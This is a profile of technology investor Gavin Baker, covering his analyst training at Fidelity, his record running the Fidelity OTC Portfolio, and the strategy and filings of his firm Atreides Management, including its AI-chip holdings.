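# Gavin Baker: his career at Fidelity and Atreides Management, and how he became an AI commentator

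## Education and training as an analyst, 1995 to 2009

Gavin Baker is an American technology investor who runs Atreides Management, the Boston firm he founded in 2019 after 18 years at the fund company Fidelity Investments. People interested in AI follow him because he began studying chip companies in 2000 and now often speaks publicly and in detail about who makes AI chips and what AI computing costs. The Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *AI投资还在继续增长！顶尖科技投资人最新对话* (2026) that Baker and another investor wrote to the board of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, when Jensen Huang was no longer chief executive, urging it not to rush the choice of a successor, and that Baker gave interviews the next day to explain why.

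Baker learned his trade as a stock analyst, someone who follows a set of companies, forecasts their profits and rates their shares as ones to buy or sell. A fund manager decides what a fund buys and can ignore the analyst's ratings. A mutual fund pools money from the public, sets a price every day and publishes its holdings and returns, so outsiders can check how its manager has done. A sector fund is a mutual fund that sticks to one industry, such as drug makers. Investors judge a fund against a benchmark, an index of comparable stocks, so a manager who gains 28% while the benchmark gains 31% has underperformed. The most important product in Baker's later career is the GPU (graphics processing unit), a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Nvidia is the main maker of GPUs, which AI companies use to train and run most large models.

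Most of the detail about Baker's early years comes from Baker himself. He gave the fullest version in March 2026 to Ted Seides, who hosts an investment podcast. Seides is a friendly listener who invests with Atreides and advises it, as he discloses on the episode's page at Capital Allocators (2026). Buyside Digest's *Gavin Baker* is a machine-made transcript of the conversation, with many names misspelled. Baker had told much the same story a month earlier on the Generating Alpha podcast, in *Episode 56* (2026). Outsiders can check the jobs, the dates and one fund's returns against biographies and a regulatory filing, but the anecdotes rest on his memory.

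### From Dartmouth to Fidelity

Baker graduated from Dartmouth College in 1999 with a bachelor of arts in economics and history, according to The Org's biography, *Gavin Baker*. He had started in history and English and cared mostly about rock climbing. He planned to live out of a pickup truck after college, climb in spring and autumn, and pay for it by working at ski resorts and on rivers. His parents asked only that he do one professional internship first.

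The one position he could get was in Boston in 1996, at the investment bank and brokerage Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette. The bank's analysts produced a stack of research reports every day, and Baker's job was to work out which clients owned the stocks covered and mail them the relevant reports. He began reading the reports before he mailed them. He told Seides that they combined history, current events, competition and the weighing of risk, and that he was hooked.

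At the end of the internship he had to write a paper of about 20 pages. He chose Cisco, which makes the routers and switches that carry internet traffic. He liked that it was an "arms dealer" to the internet, a company that sells equipment to every side and doesn't need to guess which websites will win. He already believed the internet mattered because Dartmouth students used the college's own email system heavily. The brokers who heard him present objected that the stock had already gone up so much. By Baker's account, it then rose twentyfold in four years.

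Cisco's market value passed $500 billion in March 2000, briefly making it the most valuable company in the world, then fell to around $60 billion by October 2002, as Estrada (2026) recounts in *‘Critical infrastructure for the AI era’*. The shares did not regain their old high until December 2025, when they reached $80.25. Vlastelica and Reinicke (2025), in *Cisco Shares Finally Top Dot-Com Record After More Than 25 Years*, attribute the recovery to a surge in AI spending and put the loss after the bubble at about 90%. In May 2026 the price reached $119.36. If Baker's twentyfold figure is right, someone who bought when he wrote his paper and never sold still had roughly double their money at the bottom. Someone who bought in March 2000 on the same business reasoning, which was just as good then, waited more than 25 years to break even on the price.

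During his internship, Baker spent his evenings reading Warren Buffett's letters to shareholders and Peter Lynch's books, and teaching himself accounting. He also printed out message boards from the investing site The Motley Fool, where he learned about return on invested capital, which is the profit a company earns on each dollar put into it. It is more useful to know the return on each new dollar. Back at Dartmouth, he switched his second subject from English to economics and started a small fund that traded options. In 1998 he was a research intern at Lehman Brothers in San Francisco, according to MoneyShow's *Gavin Baker*, a biography from his time at Fidelity.

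By his final year he had offers from the research departments of Goldman Sachs and Lehman. Goldman had also interviewed him for investment banking and asked about his poor grades. He said he struggled to apply himself to things that did not interest him. The interviewers pointed out that banking involves a lot of dull, detailed work, and both sides agreed not to pursue it.

Goldman and Lehman were on the sell side, where analysts write research for a bank's clients. Fidelity was on the buy side, where analysts advise their firm's own fund managers, who invest customers' money. Baker had not heard of the distinction until friends told him about a Fidelity recruiting talk. The banks' offers were due to lapse within about two days. Fidelity's recruiter, Steve Calhoun, told him the offers would not lapse, and the next day both banks gave him as long as he liked to decide. Baker says he would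 not have had a successful career in finance anywhere but Fidelity, because he would have done badly working directly for someone. His claim can't be tested, but the reason he gives fits what he had told Goldman.

### How Fidelity trained and ranked its analysts

Baker joined Fidelity in September 1999, according to his profile at The Marque. New analysts got about a month of training. Fidelity then gave each of them around 30 stocks, the phone number of each company's investor-relations officer, a note of how much Fidelity owned, and three monitors. They had no direct boss and chose how to work. One analyst might spend most of the time reading company accounts, while another might drive from one electronics shop to the next counting customers. The travel budget had no limit.

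Fidelity's basic measure of an analyst was the gap between the returns of the stocks they rated "buy" and those they rated "sell". If an analyst's buys returned 14% in a year and the sells returned 5%, the spread was nine points. The measure was designed so that an analyst could score well in a falling market or badly in a rising one. Fidelity also measured impact, meaning how far an analyst's ratings changed what the funds held, since a correct rating that every manager ignores earns customers nothing. Baker calls the system meritocratic but adds that merit sometimes took three to five years to show.

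He was probably a little less independent than he makes it sound. The career history in The Wall Street Transcript's *Investing in Durable Secular Growth Themes* (2014) lists him first as an "associate", and in *Episode 56* he mentions a senior analyst over him. Most of the dates below come from that history. The dates for the sector funds, which belong to a series called Fidelity Select, match the conference biography in SALT's *Gavin Baker*.

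| Years | What he covered | Sector fund he ran |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2000 | Cement and aggregates (sand, gravel, crushed stone) | None |
| 2000–02 | Semiconductors | None |
| 2002–05 | Pharmaceuticals | Select Pharmaceuticals, 2002–05 |
| 2005–06 | Consumer staples, tobacco, hardlines retail (durable goods) | None |
| 2006 | Large-company growth stocks | None |
| 2007–09 | Telecommunications | Select Telecommunications, 2007–09; Select Wireless, 2007–11 |

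Baker thinks cement was a good start for a technology investor, because a commodity business depends almost entirely on supply and demand. When Fidelity moved him to chips, he applied the same method. In February 2000, a month before Cisco's shares peaked, he pointed out in a note that chipmakers and their customers both held record inventories of chips, while shares were priced as if demand would keep booming. His senior analyst, Rajiv Kaul, printed 50 copies, and they took them to the fund managers together. Kaul had a direct interest in the subject because he took over a Fidelity fund of communications-equipment companies that same month, according to Fidelity's *Fund Manager Profile* of him.

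Baker says he liked two chip stocks at the time, Integrated Circuit Systems and Nvidia. He met Jensen Huang through Nvidia and found him exceptional. They have therefore known each other for about 26 years, though 金融界 puts it at nearly 30.

Baker says he misjudged the whole pharmaceutical sector and dropped from among Fidelity's top-ranked analysts to the bottom. He also recalls that the first fund he ran, when he was about 25, fell seven percentage points behind in its first month. Going by the dates, this was Select Pharmaceuticals, which he took over in March 2002. Fidelity had just hired its first team of quantitative researchers, who use statistics to work out how much of a portfolio's risk comes from factors its stocks have in common. Few managers wanted to meet them, but Baker did so for an hour or two a day for more than a year, and he credits them with teaching him how large to make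 each holding.

The fund began the year to February 2003 with $60.7 million and lost $14.5 million on its investments in a falling market. The next year it gained 27.86%, compared with 30.76% for its benchmark, a Goldman Sachs health-care index, and 38.52% for the S&P 500, as Baker reported to shareholders in Fidelity's *Annual Report* (2004). His two largest holdings, Merck and Schering-Plough, hurt the fund most, while biotechnology picks helped it.

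He also pointed out that the index included medical-equipment makers and managed-care insurers, whose earnings had grown faster than drug companies'. This excuse is fair up to a point, because a fund with three quarters of its money in drug stocks will trail a broad health-care index whenever drug stocks do, however well the manager chooses among them. By 2024 the same fund had a benchmark of pharmaceutical companies, which is a better test of a manager's choices (Fidelity, 2024). Still, his two biggest mistakes of the year were drug stocks he had picked. The figures give no reason to doubt his own description of these years as a failure, and they show no sign of the record he built later.

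He handed the fund to Harlan Carere on 12 January 2005, the start date in Fidelity's *Fund Manager Profile* of Carere, and moved to tobacco and retail. Tobacco shares then depended on lawsuits. Baker had to predict the outcomes of three cases and believed Fidelity would fire him if he got any of them wrong, so he attended every trial, read thousands of pages and found court clerks to help him interpret what he saw. He says he got the stocks right.

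While covering retail, Baker noticed that he did all his own shopping at Amazon. He asked the store chains why they weren't investing in online sales, and they said they disliked the margins. A colleague, Tim Cohen, taught him that when a product gets cheaper every month, a company that sells its stock quickly has an advantage because it bought that stock more recently, at a lower price. Baker began covering telecommunications in 2007, the year the first iPhone came out.

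### What he took from his colleagues

Even without a boss, a Fidelity analyst had to persuade dozens of fund managers, whose styles ranged from bargain hunting to buying fast-growing companies. Baker thinks this exposure to different styles mattered more to him than the formal training, because beginners tend to arrive convinced that Warren Buffett's way of investing is the only one. He watched people succeed by incompatible methods and concluded that investors need a philosophy that suits their temperament, so that they can still think clearly when they are wrong, which he says he often is.

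Baker's first lesson came from Joel Tillinghast, a value investor who looked for shares that were cheap relative to what the company owned and earned. Tillinghast held Kemet, a maker of capacitors, the small parts that store charge on circuit boards. The stock traded at about four times earnings, but capacitor makers were earning far more than they could sustain. Baker told him to sell, arguing that the stock only looked cheap because profits were about to fall by 80%. Baker dates this to four months after college, but his biographies say he was still covering cement then, so 2000 is more likely.

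Tillinghast replied by working out normalised earnings, the profit a company makes in an average year. He took Kemet's average returns on assets and on equity (what shareholders own after debts) over 10, 15 and 20 years, and applied them to the assets and equity Kemet had at the time. In an invented example, a $20 share with current earnings of $5 trades at four times earnings. If earnings drop 80%, to $1, it trades at 20 times earnings and looks expensive. But if equity is $12.50 a share and the long-run average return on it is 16%, normalised earnings are $2 and the multiple is ten.

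Tillinghast did his own version of that calculation and judged Kemet fairly cheap. He told Baker that the stock probably would fall, but that he had owned it for a long time, had bought it at a low price, and would hold it through the drop. Both men had the facts right, but Baker was forecasting the next year or so, while Tillinghast was valuing the company across a whole cycle.

Three growth-fund managers shaped his style more directly. Steven Wymer taught him to do the work himself by reading every relevant transcript, going to trade shows and companies' investor days, and never waiting for an analyst to deliver an idea. Baker says he finds it much easier to stay rational about a loss when it comes from a risk he had already considered, which is likely only if he knows the company deeply.

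As a result, when Baker became a manager he stopped caring whether Fidelity's analysts rated their stocks correctly, even though Fidelity measured them on it. He recalls one analyst whose stock ratings were among the least accurate in the department but who made him a great deal of money, because the analyst always set out every fact and the best case for and against each stock.

Baker learned from Jennifer Uhrig to panic early or double down late. An investor can sell at the first sign of trouble, or hold on and buy more once the price has fallen a long way. Hardly anyone is good at both, so it helps to know which kind of investor you are. Baker is the second kind, and looks for stocks to buy among those at their lowest price in a year. The risk is that if the company really is failing, buying more makes the loss bigger.

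Will Danoff supplied a partial remedy because, in Baker's telling, he did not care what he had done yesterday. Most people who have bought a stock every day for 100 days find it very hard to sell all of it on day 101. Baker reconciles Danoff's approach with Uhrig's rule, which it seems to contradict, by asking whether bad news falls within the range of outcomes he had expected. If it does, a lower price may be a reason to buy. News from outside that range changes the case for owning the stock, and he has to act on it. The method is sensible, but it depends heavily on an investor's honesty about what he foresaw, which is hard to judge in hindsight.

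Baker sees all of this as consistent with value investing. He argues that a growth investor who pays 60 times earnings expects profits to rise so much that in three to five years today's price will be only eight times earnings. If the market then pays 25 times earnings, the investor's money has tripled. He thinks anyone with a few years' experience gets this arithmetic right. The result depends on the profit forecast, which has to be both correct and different from what other investors expect. In 2009 Fidelity gave him a far larger fund in which to apply this approach, the OTC Portfolio.

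## Running the Fidelity OTC Portfolio, 2009 to 2017

"OTC" stands for "over the counter", an old term for trading shares through dealers instead of on the floor of an exchange. The fund's rules required Baker to keep at least 80% of its assets in stocks that trade mainly on Nasdaq or over the counter, and more than 25% in technology, according to Fidelity's *Summary Prospectus* (2017). The fund was also "non-diversified", so he could put more of its money into single companies than a diversified fund could. Its benchmark was the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the stocks listed on Nasdaq.

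Rating firms grouped the fund with "large-cap growth" funds, which buy big, fast-growing companies. But in mid-2017 it had 48% of its money in technology, compared with 29% for the group, and 15% in small companies, compared with 2%, according to Cabot Wealth Network's *Fidelity OTC (FOCPX)* (2017). In years when technology stocks led the market, a fund with so much in technology would have ranked well even under a mediocre manager. The Nasdaq Composite is therefore a fairer benchmark for Baker than the other funds are.

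Around the time Baker left, Institutional Investor (2017) put the fund's size at $12.66 billion and Fortune put it at $16 billion. The lower figure probably leaves out a class of shares sold only through workplace retirement plans. Fidelity reported to shareholders that in January 2017 the ordinary shares accounted for $10.06 billion and the retirement class for $3.09 billion. Adding a quarter to each for gains over the following months gives about $12.6 billion for the ordinary shares and about $16.4 billion for both classes.

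### The returns

Baker took over in July 2009, four months after the stock market hit bottom. The fund had just gained 24.53%, its best quarter in the ten years to 2016, so the first part of the recovery came under his predecessor. Fidelity reported these results for the ordinary shares, after costs. Turnover is roughly the share of a portfolio that the manager replaces in a year.

| Year to 31 July | Return | Turnover |
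|---|---|---|
| 2012 | −2.95% | 149% |
| 2013 | 37.93% | 116% |
| 2014 | 17.96% | 106% |
| 2015 | 21.34% | 66% |
| 2016 | 3.68% | 56% |

Longer-run averages that Fidelity published in 2020 imply a gain of about 32% in the year to July 2011.

The fund gained 291% during Baker's tenure, according to a Morningstar figure in Business Insider's *Fidelity's star tech fund manager has left the company*. That is about 18% a year for a little over eight years. Most of that gain came from the rising market. The Nasdaq Composite was below 2,000 in July 2009 and closed at 6,534.63 on 4 October 2017, a rise of at least 227% before dividends. Anyone who owned the index would have made more than three quarters of Baker's gain, and reinvesting dividends would have narrowed the gap further.

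From 2012 through 2016, the fund returned 16.78% a year after fees, slightly less than the index's 17.07%. The fund charged around 0.8% a year, while an index has no running costs, so Baker's stocks slightly outperformed the benchmark before fees. Fidelity's management fee rose and fell with the fund's performance against an index, and in the six months to January 2017 the adjustment reduced the fee by $731,000.

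Institutional Investor reported that the fund gained 31.31% in 2017 through 4 October, while the Nasdaq gained 21.92%. Compounded with the earlier figures, these returns would have turned $10,000 invested at the start of 2012 into about $28,500, compared with $26,800 in the index. The fund's lead averaged a little over one percentage point a year, and all of it came from the gains in 2017.

Baker's record looks much better against other large-cap growth funds. His fund was in the top 1% of its category in the year to early 2014, according to Kiplinger's *Fidelity OTC Fund Pays Big for Fast-Growing Firms* (2014). When he left, it had returned 19.03% a year over three years, better than 99% of its peers, according to Morningstar figures that Fortune reported. Those figures confirm, for those three years, his biography's claim that he beat 99% of his peers. The biography is the only source for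 his six awards from Lipper, another rating firm. The fund held much more technology than its peers, so a plain Nasdaq index fund would probably have ranked high among them too.

### How he chose stocks

Baker was willing to pay a lot for growth. In early 2014, according to Kiplinger, Tesla traded at 110 times its forecast earnings and Facebook at 50 times, while the market traded at 15. He bought stocks if their earnings were growing fast and their prices were already rising, or if they were cheap relative to earnings, sales or dividends. Tesla, which he first bought in 2010, met the first test, and he owned Microsoft because it was cheap.

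By 2017 Baker described his method as a "private equity approach", which meant studying companies closely and holding the biggest positions for a long time. He named artificial intelligence among the long-run trends he was investing in, along with cloud computing, internet advertising, personalised medicine and e-commerce. His trading fit the private equity description better in his later years. In the year to July 2012 he traded enough to replace the whole portfolio one and a half times, but by 2016 he was replacing just over half of it a year. At the end of March 2017 his ten largest holdings made up 46% of the fund.

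### Early 2016

Technology shares fell sharply in the first weeks of 2016. When Financial Advisor (2016) interviewed Baker, the fund had lost 22.70%, compared with about 15% for the Nasdaq, and was doing worse than 98% of its peers. Three of its software holdings, athenahealth, Workday and Zendesk, had fallen 27%, 39% and 44%. In 2015 the fund had returned 10.92%, compared with 1.38% for the S&P 500, although that index was not its benchmark.

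Baker said he felt terrible about the losses. He and his parents had money in the fund. He planned to stay calm and perhaps look at his screen less. On a flight to California he had reread the transcripts of his companies' earnings calls to check whether he had missed a change in their businesses. He concluded that the price falls had little to do with how the companies were doing, and that it made no sense to let the falls change his outlook for online shopping over the next five or ten years.

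He then doubled down late, as he says Jennifer Uhrig had taught him. The clearest example is SolarCity, a solar panel installer. *Fidelity OTC fund boosted SolarCity stake by 20 percent in May* (McLaughlin, 2016) reports that the fund owned 4.8 million shares at the end of October 2015 and that Baker kept buying as the price fell. By the end of May 2016 the fund owned 8.69 million, even though SolarCity had hurt its performance more than any other stock in the first quarter.

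Baker was right that his companies would recover. The fund gained 33% between the interview and the end of 2016, while the Nasdaq gained about 28%. But the fund finished the year up 3.11%, almost six points behind the index.

That year he also told a Forbes conference that technology was not in a bubble. He said the Nasdaq had traded at 175 times earnings in 2000 and now traded at 30, so it would have to rise from 5,000 to 30,000 to be as expensive again. The arithmetic is correct, but shares can be badly overpriced at valuations far below the highest in the index's history.

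### Tesla, Groupon and Nvidia

On 21 June 2016 Tesla offered about $2.8 billion for SolarCity, whose shares rose 25% in after-hours trading. Elon Musk was the largest shareholder in both companies. Baker's fund was then the largest mutual fund investor in SolarCity, with about 9% of the company, and the second largest in Tesla, according to Reuters' *One of Tesla’s Biggest Investors Throws Support Behind SolarCity Deal* (2016).

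About two months before the offer, Baker wrote to his investors that he foresaw "fruitful synergies" between the two companies. After the announcement, Musk said he had discussed a combination with some large shareholders. US rules allow executives to discuss general strategy with investors, but not to give selected investors important facts that the public lacks. Reuters' *Why Big Investors Like to Meet Privately With CEOs* (2016) could not establish whether Baker was among the shareholders Musk meant, and a spokesman for Fidelity and Baker declined to comment.

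Tesla paid for SolarCity in its own shares. Fidelity valued the fund's SolarCity stake at $232 million in July 2016, equal to about 920,000 Tesla shares at the following January's price. The fund's Tesla holding grew by about 930,000 shares between May and January, to 4.07 million. Sonu Kalra, who succeeded Baker, later told shareholders that the fund had increased its Tesla position significantly after the stock came under pressure in early and late 2016. The merger seems to account for most of the later increase.

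By January 2017 the fund held just over $1 billion of Tesla stock, 7.8% of its assets, and by mid-year the stock had risen about 60%. In the second quarter the fund sold almost half its holding, which Kalra described as risk management. By a rough calculation, Tesla explains about three of the nine percentage points by which the fund led the Nasdaq. If 8% of a fund rises 60%, it adds nearly five points to the return, and the same money in the index would have added a little under two. Institutional Investor, however, attributed the fund's strong year largely to Tesla. The video-game companies Activision Blizzard and Ubisoft, up 63% and 47% by mid-year, also helped.

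Baker's investors did well on SolarCity because Tesla bought it and Tesla's shares then soared. He deserves credit for his judgement of Tesla, but the outcome is much weaker evidence that he was right about SolarCity as a business, since Institutional Investor described the company as troubled when Tesla took it over.

No one acquired Groupon, which sold discount vouchers online. At the end of 2015 the fund held 10% of the company, more than any other mutual fund. The stock had lost about 70% of its value over the previous year or so, but Baker sold almost none of the fund's shares. In the six months to January 2017 the value of the stake fell from $301 million to $209 million, and only $6 million of that drop came from sales.

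He had a similar experience with the drug maker Endo International in those months. He bought another $81 million of its shares and sold $65 million, and the position lost about $104 million. He had made money by holding SolarCity through a fall, but doing the same with these stocks increased the losses.

Nvidia had been the fund's largest chip holding in July 2016, at 4.3% of assets, or roughly $574 million. By January 2017 it was 3.2%, or $414 million. Nvidia's share price had nearly doubled in that time, from about $57 to $109, so the fund must have sold more than half its shares. Cutting a stock that has risen quickly is ordinary caution, and Baker still owned a lot of it, but the decision was expensive in hindsight. Nvidia is now the fund's largest holding, at 13.6% of assets, according to Morningstar's *Fidelity OTC Portfolio FOCPX*.

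### Investing in unlisted companies

Baker also bought shares in companies that had not yet gone public. This was unusual for a mutual fund, which must let investors cash out at each day's price. Unlisted shares have no daily market price and can take months to sell. Venture capital firms, the usual buyers, mostly change their valuations only when a company raises money again, as Primack (2015) explained. Fidelity had a committee to estimate the shares' value.

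The estimates could change a lot. In the third quarter of 2015, Fidelity marked down more than a third of the 23 private companies that Primack examined in another of its funds. McLaughlin (2017) pointed out in *Fidelity Shows How Unicorns Hurt Performance at Popular Funds* that unlisted companies can also make a manager look better or worse than the benchmark, because the benchmark doesn't include them.

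Institutional Investor called Baker "a key architect" of Fidelity's investments in highly valued startups, including Uber and, before it went public, Facebook. However, a central team at Fidelity negotiated each deal and then asked the fund managers whether they wanted a share, according to Fortune (2015). Baker's fund did not always hold the largest stake. Kalra's fund held $251.5 million of one class of Uber shares in May 2017, more than twice as much of that class as Baker's fund had held in January.

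The oldest unlisted stake still in the fund in January 2017 was $3 million of the file-storage company Dropbox, which Baker bought in May 2012. Larger purchases followed, and these are some of them, with the total for everything unlisted that the fund then held:

| Company | First bought | Cost | Value, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roku (television streaming) | May 2013 | $22.1m | $40.5m |
| Uber (ride-hailing) | June 2014 | $40.0m | $117.4m |
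| Redfin (property sales) | December 2014 | $20.0m | $29.1m |
| SpaceX (rockets and satellites) | January 2015 | $14.6m | $18.8m |
| Dataminr (news alerts) | February 2015 | $28.3m | $16.0m |
| Bracket Computing (cloud software) | September 2015 | $14.8m | $6.8m |
| All unlisted holdings | | $347m | $444m |

Uber produced $77 million of the $96 million total gain. The other holdings were worth only about 6% more than Baker had paid. Venture investors expect a few big gains to make up for many disappointments, so this pattern is normal. The list leaves out companies the fund had already sold or that had since gone public, and the values are Fidelity's estimates.

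These companies made up 3.4% of the fund, so they barely affected its returns while Baker ran it, but they gave him experience of private investing. One of them, SpaceX, was the fund's fourth-largest holding in 2026, at 6.65% of assets, according to Morningstar's *Fidelity Advisor OTC Fund*. Later managers may have bought more of it.

### Departure

Baker left Fidelity in September 2017, and Kalra took over as lead manager on 18 September. The Wall Street Journal reported in October that Fidelity had dismissed Baker after an allegation of sexual harassment. Bloomberg's *After a second employee leaves over sexual harassment, Fidelity holds emergency meeting* (2017) and Merle, in The Washington Post, reported the same, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesman for Baker told the Journal that Baker "strenuously" denied the allegations and had left amicably. Fidelity did not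 discuss individuals in its public statements, but said it investigates such allegations and acts on them.

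## Founding and running Atreides Management, 2019 to 2026

Baker founded Atreides Management in Boston in January 2019 to invest in technology and consumer companies. He told Seides that he left Fidelity because he had become excited about running a venture fund and a hedge fund. Newspapers had reported that Fidelity dismissed him, which his spokesman disputed. The firm registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 3 May 2019, according to FINTRX's *ATREIDES MANAGEMENT, LP*.

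As managing partner of Atreides, Baker runs the business and decides whom to hire, how to pay them and which funds to offer. As chief investment officer, he decides what the funds buy and sell, and how much. According to WhaleWisdom, he also heads the company that controls Atreides, so nobody at the firm can easily overrule him.

He tries to make up for that by rewarding analysts who tell him he is wrong. He calls each idea a "hypothesis" because he thinks people grow attached to a thesis once they have stated it, and he wants his staff to keep looking for evidence against it. He compares each investment to an aeroplane. He pilots some, co-pilots others, and leaves the rest to analysts he trusts, though he keeps visiting the cockpit.

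A hedge fund is a private fund for institutions and wealthy people. Unlike a mutual fund such as the OTC Portfolio, it can restrict withdrawals and keep its returns private. It can also borrow to invest and take short positions, which are bets that gain when a stock falls. Managers usually charge a fee on assets and take a share of the profits, and Atreides does both.

### The case for crossover investing

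Crossover investing means having one research team invest in both listed and unlisted companies. Baker made his first private investment in 2001, while covering chips at Fidelity. At an electronics show, he found a company that could make Wi-Fi chips from ordinary silicon and asked when it would go public so he could invest. A salesman told him he could invest right away. During the negotiation, the company's lawyers asked what liquidation preferences he wanted, which determine who gets paid first if the company is sold or fails. He didn't know what those were, so he asked for the standard ones.

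Baker's case for investing in both listed and unlisted companies starts with Roku, the television streaming company. He says venture capital firms would not fund it because they feared competition from Amazon, Google and Apple. Baker followed those three companies as a stock investor and thought competing with Roku was not among their top 50 priorities, so he concluded that they were less of a threat to it than the venture firms feared.

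He thinks this matters most in AI, because listed and unlisted companies compete at every level, from chips to models. When he spoke to Seides in March 2026, he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as unlisted rivals to Google. He said he would not know how to judge an unlisted chip company without knowing the listed ones in detail, or the reverse.

Atreides's investment in Positron is an example of how this could work. In July 2025, Atreides was one of three firms that led a $51.6 million funding round for the company, according to MergerLinks' *Valor Equity Partners, Atreides Management, and DFJ Growth led a $51.6m Series* (2025). Positron makes chips for inference, which means running a trained model to answer users, and aims to reduce the money and electricity this takes. To value Positron, an investor has to know how much cheaper Nvidia's next chips will make the same work. Positron's sales,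 in turn, give an investor in Nvidia early evidence of whether customers are unhappy enough with Nvidia's prices to try a startup's chips.

Baker also values the extra time to study a company, because he says he can't understand a business properly in 90 days. By the time a company goes public, he may have followed it for three to five years, while other stock investors are starting with the prospectus. He can also offer founders an investor that can keep its shares after the company lists, whereas a venture fund normally has to sell eventually to pay its own investors.

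Most stock investors have good reasons to stay out of private companies. Unlisted shares are slow to sell, which becomes a serious problem when clients want their money back. If a fund has 20% of its assets in unlisted companies and clients withdraw half the fund's money, paying them by selling only listed stocks leaves the remaining clients with 40% of their money in shares that are hard to sell. A manager who earns a share of the profits also has a reason to prefer high estimates of the unlisted shares' value. Owning shares in a listed company can even limit an investor's access to information, since Baker accepts that a stake in a competitor may keep him out of a deal.

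Baker also warns that private markets contain more bad behaviour than people realise. Unlisted companies don't always have audited accounts or strong controls, and he cites the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX as an example. His mistakes at Fidelity included investing in WeWork, the office-rental company, although he halved his order when the price rose. He now prefers to start small and to make large investments only with people he has known for a long time. According to Kando, Atreides invests between $160,000 and more than $50 million at a time, and likes to know a founder for six months before investing more than $5 million.

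### Position sizes and short positions

Baker sizes a holding by what he calls conviction-adjusted risk and reward. He estimates what a stock could gain or lose over three to five years, then makes the position smaller if he doubts that he has thought of all the likely outcomes. He will put 10% to 15% of a fund in one stock only if he finds at least two to four others about as attractive. He told Seides that a fund with 35% in one stock and 3% to 5% in the next is in effect just that one stock.

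He also argues that an investor can trade often and still have a long horizon. If he expects a stock to double over several years and it doubles in three months, he has lost most of his reason for owning it, unless his forecast has risen too. The firm's trading in Astera Labs, whose chips connect the processors inside AI servers, fits this description. Atreides held 3.4 million shares at the end of March 2026, when the price was about $110. By the end of June the price was $483 and Atreides had sold nearly two thirds of its shares. By the end of September the price had fallen to about $350 and Atreides had doubled its remaining stake.

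Those prices and share counts come from the firm's filings as compiled by Arkolith, Equibles' *Atreides Management, LP* and HoldingsIntel's *Atreides Management, LP*. HoldingsIntel classes Atreides as a "momentum trader", its term for a firm that moves in and out of positions quickly, but also lists the firm's average holding period as 2.5 years. Baker sold Astera shares after the price rose and bought after it fell. He was less consistent with the memory-chip maker Micron, selling more than half of his shares over the summer even though the price had slipped by about 8%.

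To short a stock, a fund borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Experienced hedge fund managers told Baker to ignore the usual advice that someone from a mutual fund should learn shorting slowly. He agrees with them that shorting takes the same skill as buying, but the risk is different because a share price can rise without limit. He watches for four dangers: positions that are hard to sell, too much borrowing, too much money in one place, and too many other funds making the same bet.

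Baker wants the stocks he shorts to resemble the stocks he owns. For example, a fund with $100 from clients might hold $150 of chip stocks and short $100 of other chip stocks. If the stocks it owns fall 20% and the ones it shorts fall 26%, it loses $30 and gains $26, for a net loss of $4. If it had shorted supermarkets instead, and their shares had stayed flat, it would have lost the full $30. Baker's example of a bad pair is owning General Motors and shorting Tesla, since the two have little in common except that they make cars.

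### Growth, and the missing returns

Investment advisers report their size to the SEC on Form ADV. These are the main figures for Atreides, from RIA Intelligence's *ATREIDES MANAGEMENT, LP* and, for 2026, from Equibles and FINTRX.

| Filing | Assets | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | $414m | 9 |
| March 2020 | $605m | 12 |
| March 2021 | $2.2bn | 12 |
| March 2022 | $4.8bn | 17 |
| March 2023 | $3.87bn | 20 |
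| March 2024 | $4.7bn | 22 |
| April 2025 | $5.5bn | 24 |
| 2026 | $8.94bn | 26 |

The form counts assets without subtracting what a fund has borrowed, so it overstates how much money clients have in the firm. Atreides told regulators that it managed $3.22 billion after debts at the end of 2023, compared with $4.69 billion on the form's measure. This may be why Capital Allocators put assets at only $7 billion in March 2026. Insider Monkey's *Star Tech Investor Gavin Baker’s Top 10 Stock Picks* (2026) gives assets as about $14 billion on 30 September 2026, which may not be comparable with either.

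Atreides doesn't publish its returns, and no reliable public figure exists for any year, including 2022. The March filings mostly reflect the end of the previous year, so the fall from $4.8 billion to $3.87 billion covers 2022, when technology stocks did very badly. But investment losses, withdrawals and reduced borrowing would all lower the total, and the filings don't show how much of the fall came from each.

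The stocks Atreides owned going into 2022 suggest that it was exposed to large losses. In the last quarter of 2021, it bought $175 million of the login-software company Okta and $144 million of the payments company Block, and raised its Roku stake by more than $100 million, according to Blarkad's *Atreides Management, LP*. All three stocks lost more than half their value in 2022. Baker may have sold early or made money on shorts, so the fund's return can't be inferred from these holdings.

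Estimates of Atreides's return based on public filings can miss gains made before a company lists. HoldingsIntel gives the firm 1.5 out of 5, partly on estimated profits. Its estimate uses an assumed purchase price of about $171 a share for SpaceX, roughly the price at the end of the quarter in which the stock first appeared in the firm's filings, so it leaves out any gain before the listing.

### What the latest 13F contains

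A 13F is a quarterly filing in which large investment managers report the US-listed stocks they own, along with certain options. It is due 45 days after the quarter ends, so managers may no longer hold some of the positions by the time the filing is public. It does not include short positions, unlisted companies, cash or borrowing.

Options cause most of the confusion. An option is the right to sell a stock (a put) or buy it (a call) at a set price, so a put gains value when the stock falls and a call gains value when it rises. Managers report an option at the full value of the shares it covers, although the option usually costs a small fraction of that. They don't report the set price or the expiry date.

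WhaleWisdom, for example, lists the Invesco QQQ Trust, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index of large Nasdaq companies, as Atreides's largest holding in September 2025. But WhaleWisdom's total for that quarter is $1.28 billion higher than HoldingsIntel's total for stocks alone, and the gap is large enough to include the whole QQQ position. The position was therefore almost certainly made up of options, and probably puts, which Atreides has reported on QQQ in other quarters. Puts gain value when the fund's price falls, so Baker was probably betting against the index rather than investing in it.

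For 30 September 2026 Atreides reported $10.7 billion of stocks. The table gives its eight largest stock holdings and four largest option positions.

| Position | 30 June 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $4.67bn | $4.1bn |
| Astera Labs (AI server chips) | $588m | $875m |
| Meta | $227m | $633m |
| Cerebras (AI chips) | $687m | $620m |
| Ciena (optical networks) | $338m | $366m |
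| Nvidia | $250m | $337m |
| Micron (memory chips) | $821m | $323m |
| Unity (video-game software) | $293m | $316m |
| Puts on QQQ | $2.36bn | $3.8bn |
| Calls on Meta | $676m | $1.4bn |
| Puts on SMH, a fund of chip stocks | None | $1.2bn |
| Calls on Alphabet | None | $688m |

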